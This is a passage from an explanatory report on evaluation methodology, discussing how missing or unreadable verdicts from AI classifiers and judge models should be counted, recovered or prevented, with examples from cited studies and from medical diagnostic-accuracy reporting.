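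## Should a missing verdict count as a wrong answer?

An evaluator with a missing verdict can count it as wrong, leave it out of the score or try to recover it from the reply. The right choice depends on the purpose of the test. A shop choosing an auditor wants to know how many usable decisions it will get, while a researcher may want to know how well a model judges, whatever happens to its output afterwards. The same model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

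### Counting it as wrong

The usual argument for counting a missing verdict as wrong is that the user needed a decision and did not get one. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to ten models that read 123 legal contracts. For each contract, a model had to label 17 statements as supported by the contract, contradicted by it or not mentioned in it. One such statement was that the party receiving confidential information may share it with its employees. A reply was valid only if it had a permitted label for all 17 statements, so one truncated reply lost 17 verdicts.

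Two small models, Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3.5 9B, reasoned before they answered and had 32,768 tokens for the reasoning and the labels together. The smaller one ran out on six contracts and the larger one on a single contract. The published counts give these accuracies:

| Model | Valid replies | Missing labels wrong | Missing labels dropped | Missing labels all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 117 of 123 | 74.2% | 78.0% | 79.1% |
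| Qwen3.5 9B | 122 of 123 | 79.1% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| JEV | 123 of 123 | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 123 of 123 | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

JEV, the purpose-built classifier from the fifteen-judge study, beats Qwen3.5 4B if the missing labels count as wrong and loses to it if they are dropped. Gemini 3.5 Flash beats both Qwen models under any rule.

Zhang and colleagues treat running out of tokens as a failure of the tested configuration, which includes both the model and the token cap. They also include failed attempts in their time and cost figures, since users wait and pay for those too. The median wait per contract was 87 seconds for Qwen3.5 4B, compared with 1.2 seconds for JEV.

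Counting missing verdicts as wrong also allows a fair comparison when one setting is more accurate but produces fewer valid replies. In a separate test with 360 requests, the researchers turned on reasoning for Qwen3.5 9B, raised its token cap and changed how it chose each token. Accuracy rose from 74.2% to 82.5%, even with the three missing verdicts counted as wrong. Valid replies fell from 360 to 357, so comparing validity rates alone would have favoured the less accurate setting.

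One objection to counting a missing verdict as wrong is that it rewards guessing. On a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of each answer, a model that guesses scores about 50%, while a model that gives no verdict scores zero. But the shop might prefer "I cannot tell" to a guess, because it can then have a person check the message.

The rule also doesn't match how any real system behaves. To be wrong about every missing verdict, the shop's software would have to send every violation that lacks a verdict and block every harmless reply that lacks one, which it could do only if it already had the correct labels. Attempted-item accuracy is therefore the worst case for a deployed system, and the real result is usually better.

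A missing verdict may also not be the model's fault. One of the 360 requests that Zhang and colleagues sent to Gemini 3.1 Pro ended with no recorded answer, and the error record does not show whether the connection failed or the software could not decode the response. They counted it as a failure. One such request hardly matters, but an outage can remove a large part of a test.

### Leaving it out

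Excluding a missing verdict is easiest to justify when it is missing for reasons unrelated to the model. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) describes software that tests models on business tasks, including translating database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. During one outage, the software could not reach the model's provider and recorded 109 pieces of code as failed translations. Anyone reading the results would have blamed the model for these failures.

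The software now labels such cases "inconclusive". It has separate labels for code that failed its checks, code it skipped because an earlier piece had failed, and code it could not attempt. Grynets and colleagues apply the same principle to the models that help run the tests. If the software cannot reach the model that decides whether a set of results is trustworthy, it records no decision instead of "no".

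Software needs a way to tell an outage from a request that fails because of its content. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a study of whether models report unfinished work, describes software that responds to a failure by sending a test request of the same kind and a similar size. If that fails too, the software records an outage, stops the run and does not count the attempt against the item. If the test request succeeds, the original item is the more likely cause, and the failure may be evidence about the model or the prompt.

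Some researchers also exclude replies that arrive but cannot be read. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks such as adding and sorting numbers. They checked their parser by hand on 500 replies and report a success rate of 98.7%. They sort the remaining 1.3% into three groups:

- 47% gave several contradictory answers.
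- 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens with nothing to mark it.
- 22% were broken outputs, such as one character repeated without end.

(Since 1.3% of 500 is only six or seven replies, the percentages presumably come from a larger set.)

Srivastava and colleagues argue for leaving these replies out because the problems are "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations", but that is a reason to count them as wrong. If a model gives two different totals for the same sum, the model is at fault, and leaving the reply out hides the fault. The buried answers are a partial exception, because a person or a better parser might find them. The researchers list extraction bias from parsers among the study's limitations.

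It is also unclear whether they applied the rule. Their printed pseudocode adds every reply to the total, including unreadable ones, which would count those as wrong. The choice could affect one of their main findings, that reasoning models do much worse with few tokens. Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 53.5% with a cap of 1,024 tokens. Leaving out replies that the cap cut off before they reached an answer would make that fall look smaller.

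A better argument for exclusion is that bad formatting is often much easier to fix than bad judgement. For example, when Devstral Small 2 put its JSON inside Markdown fences, the parser rejected a third of its verdicts for reasons unrelated to whether the model can recognise the better of two answers. A researcher who wants to measure that ability has good reason to exclude the rejected verdicts. But the remaining verdicts may come from easier items, so valid-only accuracy can still be a poor estimate of the model's ability.

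Exclusion can also give a good score to a nearly useless model. An auditor that answered one easy message correctly and gave no verdict on the other 199 would have a valid-only accuracy of 100%. Grynets and colleagues recommend checking any measure by scoring a system that does nothing. In their own tests, an empty translation beat the real one on every headline measure they had published by then. One reason was that their similarity measure treated two empty outputs as a perfect match, and Oracle printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 pieces of code.

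In the shop's test of 200 replies, 80 were violations. An auditor that never answered would score 0% if missing verdicts counted as wrong, 40% if they counted as "violation" and 60% if they counted as "no violation". If the shop dropped missing verdicts, it would have none left to score.

### Recovering the verdict

If an unreadable reply contains a decision, a more tolerant parser or a second model may be able to extract it. The largest test of this approach is in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, where 68 models audited code for security faults. Each test item paired a function that had a known fault with its repaired version. A model got a pair right only if it called the faulty function "vulnerable" and the repaired one "not vulnerable".

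The researchers scored every model twice, first from its stated verdicts and then from the verdicts that three other models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-120b) extracted from its full analyses. These three models rarely disagreed with a stated verdict, so the share of pairs a scored model got right changed by a median of only 0.1 percentage points.

A few models' scores changed far more:

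| Model under test | Pairs right, original parser | Pairs right, after recovery | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, altered to stop refusals | 0.6% | 16% to 18% | Its analyses often contradicted its verdict lines |
| A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 16% to 20% | 19% of its replies had no verdict line |
| VulnLLM-R-7B | 7% | 12% | It often wrote "Correct Answer:" instead of "Verdict:" |
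| Ministral 3 8B | 8.3% | 11.4% | It put the verdict in bold, which the parser missed |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 6.4% | gpt-oss-120b read some "not vulnerable" verdicts as "vulnerable" |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 13.2% | 5.7% | gpt-oss-120b lowered the score |

Ministral's verdicts were the simplest to recover. The original parser missed the bold verdicts for 14.1% of the functions, and a parser that ignored the formatting reduced this to 0.5%. The label was already in the text, so recovering it required no second model and left little room for error.

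Using a second model to read the verdicts was less reliable. The original verdict lines from GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7-Flash were almost always readable, so one reader, gpt-oss-120b, mainly replaced verdicts that the parser had already found. It also lowered the scores of the Qwen3.6 models by 6 to 11 percentage points, while the other two readers lowered them by 3 at most. Almost all of its disagreements changed "not vulnerable" to "vulnerable". A researcher who used only this reader would have concluded that some of the best models were much worse than they were.

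A higher score after recovery does not prove that the recovered verdicts are accurate either. A program that tossed a coin for each function would get 25% of the pairs right, which is a higher score than 65 of the 68 models achieved. Filling in missing verdicts at random could therefore have raised most models' scores.

The outputs with no verdict line are the real test of recovery, since a parser can't extract a verdict from them. The readers gave nearly all of them a verdict, but nobody knows how many contained a conclusion.

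Some recovered verdicts had no basis. In a smaller check that used commercial models as readers, Grok 4.3 gave a verdict of "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty outputs. The prompt's wording probably contributed. It asked whether the analysis concludes that the function contains an exploitable vulnerability, and the reader could reply only true or false. "False" is a reasonable answer for an empty analysis, but the researchers' software recorded it as "not vulnerable". A third option, such as "no conclusion", would have separated analyses with no conclusion from those that concluded the function was not vulnerable.

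Recovery can also reorder a whole ranking. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation and scored the same answers in three ways. The first, strict scoring, matched the text and numbers in each answer against a reference. The second used the verdict of a small judge model, Phi-4-mini. The third accepted an answer if either of the first two did.

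| Scoring method | Range of accuracy | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 75.1% to 89.7% | 12th |
| Judge only | 87.2% to 94.8% | Tied for 7th |
| Strict or judge | 94.1% to 98.0% | Tied for 1st |

Only Kimi K2 had the same rank under strict and judge-only scoring, and no model kept its rank under all three methods. The DeepSeek model rose from last under strict scoring to a tie for first under the either-or rule because the judge accepted 93 of the 99 answers it reviewed that strict scoring had rejected. Under that rule, the judge could accept answers that strict scoring had rejected but could not reject answers that it had accepted. Under judge-only scoring, where the judge could do both, the model came seventh. Anyone who uses a second model to recover verdicts should therefore also run it on the accepted replies and check how often it would change those verdicts.

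These results probably overstate the effect on binary classifiers. The judge did not review the 62 yes-or-no questions, which Pall scored by the first word of the answer, so all the changes came from more open questions. The judge was also fallible, agreeing with another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on only 79.9% of the 874 answers both had read. The test settings also contributed to the DeepSeek model's last place, since its strict score rose by 10.6 percentage points in a later run with a different token cap and other changes.

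Pall still defends the strict score for companies whose software needs answers in a fixed format, because that software would fail on those 93 answers, however good they are. The judge's score is more useful to a company that could add its own judge. A recovered verdict should count towards a deployed system's score only if that system would recover it too.

### Defaults in evaluation software

Many evaluators never choose a counting rule because their software already has one. In the 2025 releases of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used tool from the research group EleutherAI, the standard filter for extracting an answer with a search pattern returns "[invalid]" if it finds no match. An exact-match score then counts the reply as wrong. For many multiple-choice tests, the tool instead compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the permitted answers, so there is no reply to parse.

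Inspect, a tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had a similar default in 2025. Its pattern-matching scorer marked a reply incorrect if the pattern did not match. Its scorer for answers graded by a judge also returned "incorrect" if it could not find a grade in the judge's reply, so the model that wrote the answer lost the mark because of the judge's failure. An evaluator who compares several models with an unreliable judge could mistake the judge's formatting errors for differences between the models.

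### What a deployed system does instead

Once the shop's auditor is in use, a missing verdict leaves the shop to decide whether to send the chatbot's reply to the customer, block it or ask a member of staff to check it. The shop could miss a violation if it sends the reply or stop a harmless one if it blocks it. A staff check takes time and money, and people make mistakes too.

In the shop's test, 20 of the 200 replies had no verdict, and 14 of those 20 were violations. If staff always judge correctly, the three actions lead to these results:

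| Action when the verdict is missing | Violations sent to customers | Harmless replies blocked | Replies for staff to check | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the reply | 22 of 80 | 9 of 120 | 0 | 84.5% |
| Block the reply | 8 of 80 | 15 of 120 | 0 | 88.5% |
| Ask staff | 8 of 80 | 9 of 120 | 20 | 91.5% |

None of these accuracies matches the auditor's attempted-item accuracy of 81.5% or its valid-only accuracy of 90.6%. To predict how the whole system will perform, the shop has to score the action its software will take.

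The most accurate action is not always the cheapest. Let q be the share of violations among the replies with no verdict. The expected cost of each missing verdict is:

- send the reply: q × the cost of a missed violation
- block the reply: (1 − q) × the cost of blocking a harmless reply
- ask staff: the cost of one check

Suppose a missed violation costs the shop $40, a wrongly blocked reply costs $5 and a staff check costs $2. In the test, q is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Sending a reply with no verdict then costs $28 on average and blocking it costs $1.50, so blocking is the cheapest of the three options. But if the shop assumed that q equalled the 40% share of violations among all 200 replies, it would expect blocking to cost $3 and would choose staff checks instead. It can avoid this mistake by having someone read a sample of the replies that got no verdict.

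A system "fails open" if it lets items through when a check breaks, and "fails closed" if it blocks them. Failing open is especially risky when somebody wants to get past the check. For example, if very long messages make a spam filter's model run out of tokens, a spammer can get past the filter by writing them. Failing closed prevents this, but an outage would then block every message.

A system can also fail open without anyone noticing. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) examines a set of automatic checks already in use. The records show the same "pass" whether a check found nothing or did not run, so nobody can tell from them which items were checked. The paper recommends recording one of three results for each check: it found a problem, it ran and found none, or it did not run. If the shop's software stored only "sent" or "blocked", its records would not distinguish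 the 14 violations without a verdict from replies that the auditor had cleared or flagged.

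## What raises the validity rate, and what does it cost?

The shop can prevent many missing verdicts by changing its prompt, its settings or how it reads the answer. These changes add expense, take time or reduce accuracy, and some raise the validity rate only by replacing missing verdicts with hasty ones.

### A clearer answer line

Rewriting the prompt costs the least. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, ran nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a three-step question-answering task. Each step had to return JSON that followed a schema, which included limits on the length of some fields. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrapped its JSON in Markdown fences, as Devstral Small 2 did with its verdicts, so Verma tried two other prompts:

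| Prompt | Attempts | Replies in fences | Replies rejected for any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,066 | 49.0% | 64.9% |
| Stricter format instruction | 189 | 33.9% | 52.4% |
| Worked examples | 176 | 25.0% | 50.0% |

The new prompts were tried far fewer times than the original, and the questions were not matched, so the size of the gains is uncertain. Half of the replies still failed, and rejections fell by less than fences did. Many replies without fences broke another rule, usually a length limit.

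A detailed schema can also cause invalid replies. Of GPT-4o's 40 rejected replies, 29 were the schema itself instead of an answer that followed it.

Even the choice of labels affects the validity rate. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) showed small judge models pairs of responses in both orders and asked for exactly one character to indicate the better response. On JudgeBench, Qwen3-8B began its reply with a label in both orders for 50.6% of pairs with the labels X and Y, 66.1% with A and B, and 67.6% with 1 and 2. On LLMBar, a set of simpler comparisons, it did so for every pair with X and Y.

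### More tokens or less reasoning

A reasoning model that runs out of tokens needs a larger token cap or a lower reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much it reasons before it answers. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports a test of GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims in which the cap had to be adjusted. For each claim, the model read a document and decided whether it supported the claim. The request listed the permitted labels, SUPPORTED and NOT_SUPPORTED.

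In an early run, the cap was 16 tokens and 84 claims got no answer. Every failed call had used exactly 16 tokens. The researchers concluded that hidden reasoning had used up the cap, and they describe the failure as their own configuration error. They then raised the cap to 256 tokens for low effort and 4,096 for high effort, and every claim got a valid verdict:

| Effort | Prompt | Token cap | Valid verdicts | Balanced accuracy on valid verdicts |
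|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | First version | 16 | 411 of 495 | 77.55% |
| Low | First version | 256 | 495 of 495 | 73.06% |
| Low | Corrected version | 256 | 495 of 495 | 73.83% |
| High | Corrected version | 4,096 | 495 of 495 | 74.11% |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones. The researchers calculated it for each of eleven datasets and took the mean.)

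GPT-6 Astra gave the same verdict under both caps on all 411 claims it answered the first time. The fall from 77.55% to 73.06% between the first two rows therefore comes entirely from adding the 84 claims that had lacked verdicts, which were harder for it.

Raising the token cap doesn't increase the cost of replies that would have fit under the lower cap. At low effort, the replies averaged 10 tokens and the longest had 134. At high effort, they averaged 45 tokens and the longest had 519, so a cap of 256 tokens would have cut that reply off. High effort raised the cost of checking 1,000 claims from $8.93 to $10.70, and the 0.3-point gain in accuracy is too small to distinguish from noise.

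Low effort was a good tradeoff here, but the prompt also forbade reasoning in the reply, and even at high effort the typical reply used only 21 reasoning tokens. Reasoning may help much more on other tasks, as it seemed to help Qwen3.5 9B in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

JEV, the purpose-built classifier, also had a validity rate of 100% on the 495 claims. This was not an independent measurement, because do Rosario and Atef had drawn the claims from those JEV answered in an earlier run, which excluded any on which it had failed. They point this out and make no claim about how often JEV fails.

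Even a fairly measured validity rate of 100% would give little information about the verdicts themselves. JEV accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra accepted 14.1%, although their balanced accuracy was almost the same. JEV was also far cheaper, at about five cents per 1,000 claims.

### Retries

If a share m of replies is unreadable and each attempt is independent, the share still unreadable after r retries is m^(r+1). With m at 10%, two retries would leave 0.1%. Real failures cluster on particular items and models, so retries usually recover fewer verdicts than the formula implies.

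In the study of structured output, Verma allowed up to three retries and added the error message to the prompt each time. Of 2,896 first attempts, 75.7% were valid. Retries raised this to 99.1% but increased the number of requests by 38%. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved the most. All 475 of its first attempts were invalid because they were in code fences, but 451 eventually succeeded. It averaged 9.36 attempts for each completed three-step task, while a model that never failed would need three.

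The 24 cases that never succeeded also had a field that was too long from the start, but the first error message reported only the broken JSON. By the time a message reported the excess length, the model had one of its four attempts left in 23 of these cases and two in the other. Verma suggests removing the fences before checking the reply, so that the first message reports the excess length, but has not tested this.

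Retrying can also change which verdicts the shop gets. Suppose a message is borderline, and the auditor would call it a violation half the time if it always finished. It argues for a violation at greater length, so 60% of those replies are readable, compared with 90% of the replies that clear the message. On the first attempt, the shop gets "violation" 30% of the time, "no violation" 45% of the time and nothing 25% of the time. If it retries until it can read a verdict, then:

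probability of "violation" = 30% / (30% + 45%) = 40%

Retrying eliminates the missing verdicts, but the auditor then labels the message a violation 40% of the time instead of 50%. This happens because each retry favours the shorter answer, just as the first attempt did.

*UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests whether models can produce random values from a given distribution, retries invalid outputs up to five times. Values outside the permitted range count as invalid, so a model that often produces impossible values is scored only on its possible ones. The paper states that retrying does not bias its measures. That would be true if failures were unrelated to the value the model was going to give, but here some failures depend on that value.

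*UnpredictaBench* reports how often each model needed a retry. On its real-world tasks, the rate was 68.6% for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.0% for GPT-5.4. Capable models did not always do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, needed a retry 10.9% of the time on text and code.

Retries can also inflate accuracy. *Handling Errors*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its Inspect software, warns that inputs which trigger an error get more attempts, which may raise their chance of success. For example, an auditor might run out of tokens mainly when its reasoning has gone wrong. Retries would give it another chance on those messages, while any readable wrong verdict would stand.

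An evaluator who retries therefore needs to keep the first-attempt rate and the number of attempts. Without them, Verma's results would show only a validity rate of 94.9% for Haiku 4.5.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents unreadable labels by controlling each token as the model generates it. The model first assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then:

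1. works out which tokens could continue a permitted answer
2. sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking
3. divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again
4. chooses a token from those that remain, and repeats the process until the answer is complete

Suppose that each of the shop's labels is a single token, and the auditor is about to begin its reply with an explanation:

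| First token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | 70% | 0% |
| "This" | 20% | 0% |
| "VIOLATION" | 4% | 40% |
| "NO_VIOLATION" | 6% | 60% |

Z is 4% + 6%, or 10%, so each label becomes ten times as likely. The shop is certain to get a label it can read. But the model had a 90% chance of starting an explanation that might have settled the question, and the mask rules that out. The verdict therefore depends on the small difference between 4% and 6%, which were the labels' probabilities before any reasoning.

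For a one-token label, this gives the same odds as retrying until the reply starts with a label, but needs only one request. Longer labels add another distortion. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) explain in *The Format Tax* that the mask checks each token without accounting for where the permitted continuations lead. Suppose "NO_VIOLATION" consists of the tokens "NO" and "_VIOLATION", and the auditor would have written "NO CLEAR ANSWER". The mask permits "NO", then only "_VIOLATION", so an undecided reply becomes a verdict that clears the message.

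*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking cannot make the correct answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the mask permits that answer, because masking divides the answer's probability by numbers no greater than 1. In the example, if "NO_VIOLATION" is correct, its probability rises from 6% to 60%.

The proof applies to attempted-item accuracy, which counts an unreadable answer as wrong. Valid-only accuracy doesn't change, because the right and wrong labels both become ten times as likely. The proof does not cover a mask that removes the reasoning. If the auditor would have been right 90% of the time after reasoning first, forcing an immediate label can make it less accurate.

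The mask adds some computation at every token, and more when the format is complicated. It also doesn't prevent a reply from being cut off at the token cap.

### Do format rules harm reasoning?

A dispute over whether strict formats lower scores began in 2024 with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues), which compared free-text answers with answers in formats such as JSON. On reasoning tasks, scores usually fell as the format became stricter. Unreadable replies did not explain the drop. On a task that required joining the last letters of several names, Llama 3 8B scored 38 points lower in JSON, although only 0.15% of its JSON replies were unreadable.

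The order of the fields explained some of it. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode, a setting meant to produce valid JSON, always put the answer before the reason, so the written reasoning could not inform the answer. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better. Tam and colleagues thought this was because it narrowed the choice of answers.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, replied for .txt, a company that works on structured generation and so had an interest in the result. Kurt objected that the comparison used different prompts. One JSON prompt told the model "You must use the tool" but never named a tool or mentioned JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompts and ran Llama 3 8B again:

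| Task | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

These gains are small, but they contradict the large losses in the original study. Tam and colleagues had also found only a modest effect with a newer tool, OpenAI's software for enforcing a full schema. With it, GPT-4o mini scored 2.9 points lower in mathematics than it did with free text, and 3.0 points higher on last letters.

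Later tests separate the request for a format from its enforcement. Lee and colleagues gave six open models problems in mathematics, science and logic:

| Setting | Replies in the right format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | Not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the accuracy loss appeared when the format was requested. The researchers also accepted correct answers from badly formatted replies, so enforcing the format could not raise accuracy by making more answers readable. Enforcement would have helped a team with a strict parser.

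Newer closed models mostly avoided the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did about as well or better, on average, when the prompt requested a format. But when the software forced GPT-5.4 nano to use XML, another structured format, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. Some of its replies had the right structure but contained placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Its accuracy did not fall with JSON, so the problem was specific to this model and certain formats.

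Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models and found that enforcing the output format consistently matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same. The gains were most consistent when the mask also excluded impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters. For a yes-or-no verdict, a list of two permitted labels also excludes impossible answers.

In other tests, enforcing a format lowered scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports drops of 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Castillo, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, reports that Gemini's score on the shuffled-objects task was 97.15% in free text and 86.18% with an enforced schema. The shop therefore has to measure the effect on the model and software it will use.

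Accuracy falls most when the format leaves no room to reason. In one test in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini had to answer hard mathematics problems through a function call, a structured request to another program. It wrote no reasoning before the call, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The calls were readable, but most of the answers were wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes this outcome in small models as "wrong answer, valid schema".

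The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the verdict. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, answering in free text and then converting the answer in a second request significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Turning on hidden reasoning improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11. The method in *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) does both steps in one request by switching on the mask when the model generates a chosen token, such as the one that normally ends a reply. This added fewer than 15 tokens in the paper's later tests.

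Most of these tests used mathematics or logic problems. A simple check for a forbidden phrase may need no reasoning, so asking for an immediate label could reduce the shop's accuracy only slightly. Accuracy is more likely to drop on the borderline refund message.

### Reading the first token

An evaluator with access to a model's token probabilities can compare the probabilities of the two labels at the start of the reply and take the more probable one as the verdict. This takes less compute than generating a reply and always gives a verdict, but it has the same weakness as a mask on the first token.

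Villuri and colleagues measured this weakness in five open judges of up to 8 billion parameters. On JudgeBench, the three Qwen3 models would not have begun their answer with a label in at least one of the two orders for 12% to 49% of pairs, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5 mini, the figure was under 3%.

The researchers compared first-token verdicts with verdicts from full replies of up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if the first reply was unreadable. They focused on 924 Qwen3 pairs where the judge had not begun with a label in both orders. A consistent judge should pick the same response after the two are swapped, so its verdict should move to the other position. The first-token verdict stayed with the same position in 829 pairs (89.7%), compared with 47.5% of pairs for the full replies. In 827 of those 829 pairs, it chose whichever response came first, so the first-token verdicts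 mostly reflected the order of the responses.

Accuracy differed by less than one point in seven of the ten combinations of judge, test and labels, and by 6.7 points at most. The judges' accuracy on these pairs was close to chance even when they wrote a full reply, so replacing their verdicts with "the first one" lost few correct answers. An evaluator who checked only validity and accuracy would probably have missed the problem.

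A judge's final verdict sometimes differs from the label at the start of its reply. In samples of 300 pairs for each of four judges, the full reply ended with the other label in 0% to 5.5% of the cases the parser could read. For example, a judge would begin with "X" and then explain why response Y was better.

A mixed procedure accepts the first token as the verdict if that token is a label and generates a full reply otherwise. Across the ten combinations, it needed a full reply for 1,678 of 11,596 presentations, which avoided 85.5% of the generations. The share avoided ranged from 58.9% to 100%, depending on how often the judge began with a label. Occasionally, the procedure accepts a verdict that the judge would have reversed if it had continued.

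These results come only from small open models, and the comparison of first-token and full verdicts depends on the Qwen3 family, because the other judges almost always began with a label. Many of the strongest models cannot be tested this way. OpenAI's service, for example, rejected Do Rosario and Atef's request for token probabilities from GPT-6 Astra.

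## How should models be compared and validity reported alongside accuracy?

A fair comparison between a purpose-built classifier and a general-purpose model must account for missing verdicts and for the difference between a score and a verdict.

### Scores against verdicts

The answer format can change which model looks better even when no verdicts are missing. *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) compares a small purpose-built auditor, with 146 million parameters, to a leading general-purpose model acting as a judge on the same 720 chatbot replies. Half of the replies came from prompts meant to bring out a bad trait, such as flattery or invented memories of the user, and half from matching neutral prompts.

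Shin scored the auditor and the judge on two targets. "Exposure" means the reply came from one of the trait prompts. "Manifestation" means the trait appeared in the reply, which happened in 61.4% of the replies to those prompts. Shin measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

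| Output compared | Exposure: auditor | Exposure: judge | Manifestation: auditor | Manifestation: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's score, judge's yes or no | 0.804 | 0.718 | 0.690 | 0.811 |
| Scores from both | 0.804 | 0.834 | 0.690 | 0.958 |
| Yes or no from both | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.660 | 0.811 |

On exposure, the auditor reaches 0.804, compared with 0.718 for the judge when it gives a single verdict and 0.834 when it gives a score. The second gap is small enough to be noise, so we can safely conclude only that the auditor's lead disappears when the judge gives a score.

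AUROC puts a yes-or-no verdict at a disadvantage because the verdict creates ties. Every flagged reply has the same score, so AUROC is the average of recall and specificity. A graded score can also rank the flagged replies against each other.

The judge's rise from 0.718 to 0.834 reflects more than the change in format, because its question also changed. The yes-or-no version asked about manifestation, while the scored version asked about exposure directly. The last row of the table is a cleaner test of format because it changes only the auditor's output. Converting the auditor's scores to verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 cut its AUROC on exposure from 0.804 to 0.736 and left a lead too small to distinguish from noise.

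The study is about output format, not missing verdicts, and its counts of right and wrong verdicts cover all 720 replies. The manifestation labels came from one automatic judge, so the general-purpose judge's high scores on manifestation may partly reflect agreement between two similar models. Unlike the judge, the auditor had been trained on exposure labels.

The shop could avoid this problem by using a threshold to turn a classifier's scores into verdicts before comparing them with another model's verdicts. It would have to choose the threshold before the test or on separate messages, because tuning it on the test messages would overstate the classifier's performance.

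A comparison could also ask both models for scores. Li and colleagues did this with JEV and fourteen language models, but the scores gave the language models another way to fail. Probabilities written as text are also coarse. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true. Across 13,056 answers, each model that wrote its probability as text used fewer than 100 different values. A version of one model with a numerical output instead of text used at least 18 times as many.

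The classifier can also fail, for example when its connection drops or a message is too long for it, so its validity rate has to be measured like any other model's.

### The checklist in medicine

Medical researchers have a standard checklist for studies of tests that sometimes give no clear result. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, list 30 items that every study of a medical test's accuracy should report. These include:

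- how the researchers handled results that were neither positive nor negative (item 15)
- how they handled missing data (item 16)
- a table of the test's results against the patients' true condition (item 23)

In *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) recommend always reporting the number of unclear results and their causes. Some tests give no clear result for up to 40% of patients, which limits their usefulness however accurate the other results are. They also recommend including counts in the results table, not only percentages, because researchers quite often miscalculate sensitivity and specificity.

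The checklist leaves the choice of counting rule to the researchers. In the BMJ in 2012, Schuetz and colleagues recommended "intention to diagnose". *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that under this rule, a patient with no clear result counts as a false negative if they have the disease and a false positive if they don't. The equivalent for a language model is to score every missing verdict as wrong.

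Schuetz and colleagues applied the rule to 26 studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, analysed the same 26 studies again and got these results:

| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Count them as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
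| Count them as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Count them as wrong (intention to diagnose) | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Ma and colleagues object that intention to diagnose makes a test look worse than it is. They simulated a test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, then removed 10% of the results at random. Leaving out the missing results gave almost exactly the right values, while intention to diagnose gave values about 12% too low. This is a good objection when the aim is to measure how well the scan works when it is readable. It matters less to a hospital that wants to know how many patients will get a correct answer, because patients with unreadable scans also need a correct answer.

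Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues concluded in *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (2013) that no single rule for handling inconclusive results is best and that the analysis should match how doctors will use the test. Their example is a study of CT scans for bladder cancer. Five of its 747 results were technical failures unrelated to the disease, so the researchers reported them but left them out of the analysis. Another 111 scans were readable but inconclusive. The scan was right 99% of the time when those 111 were excluded, but 84% when they were counted in the total. The lower figure is the 99% multiplied by the 85% of scans that gave a clear result.

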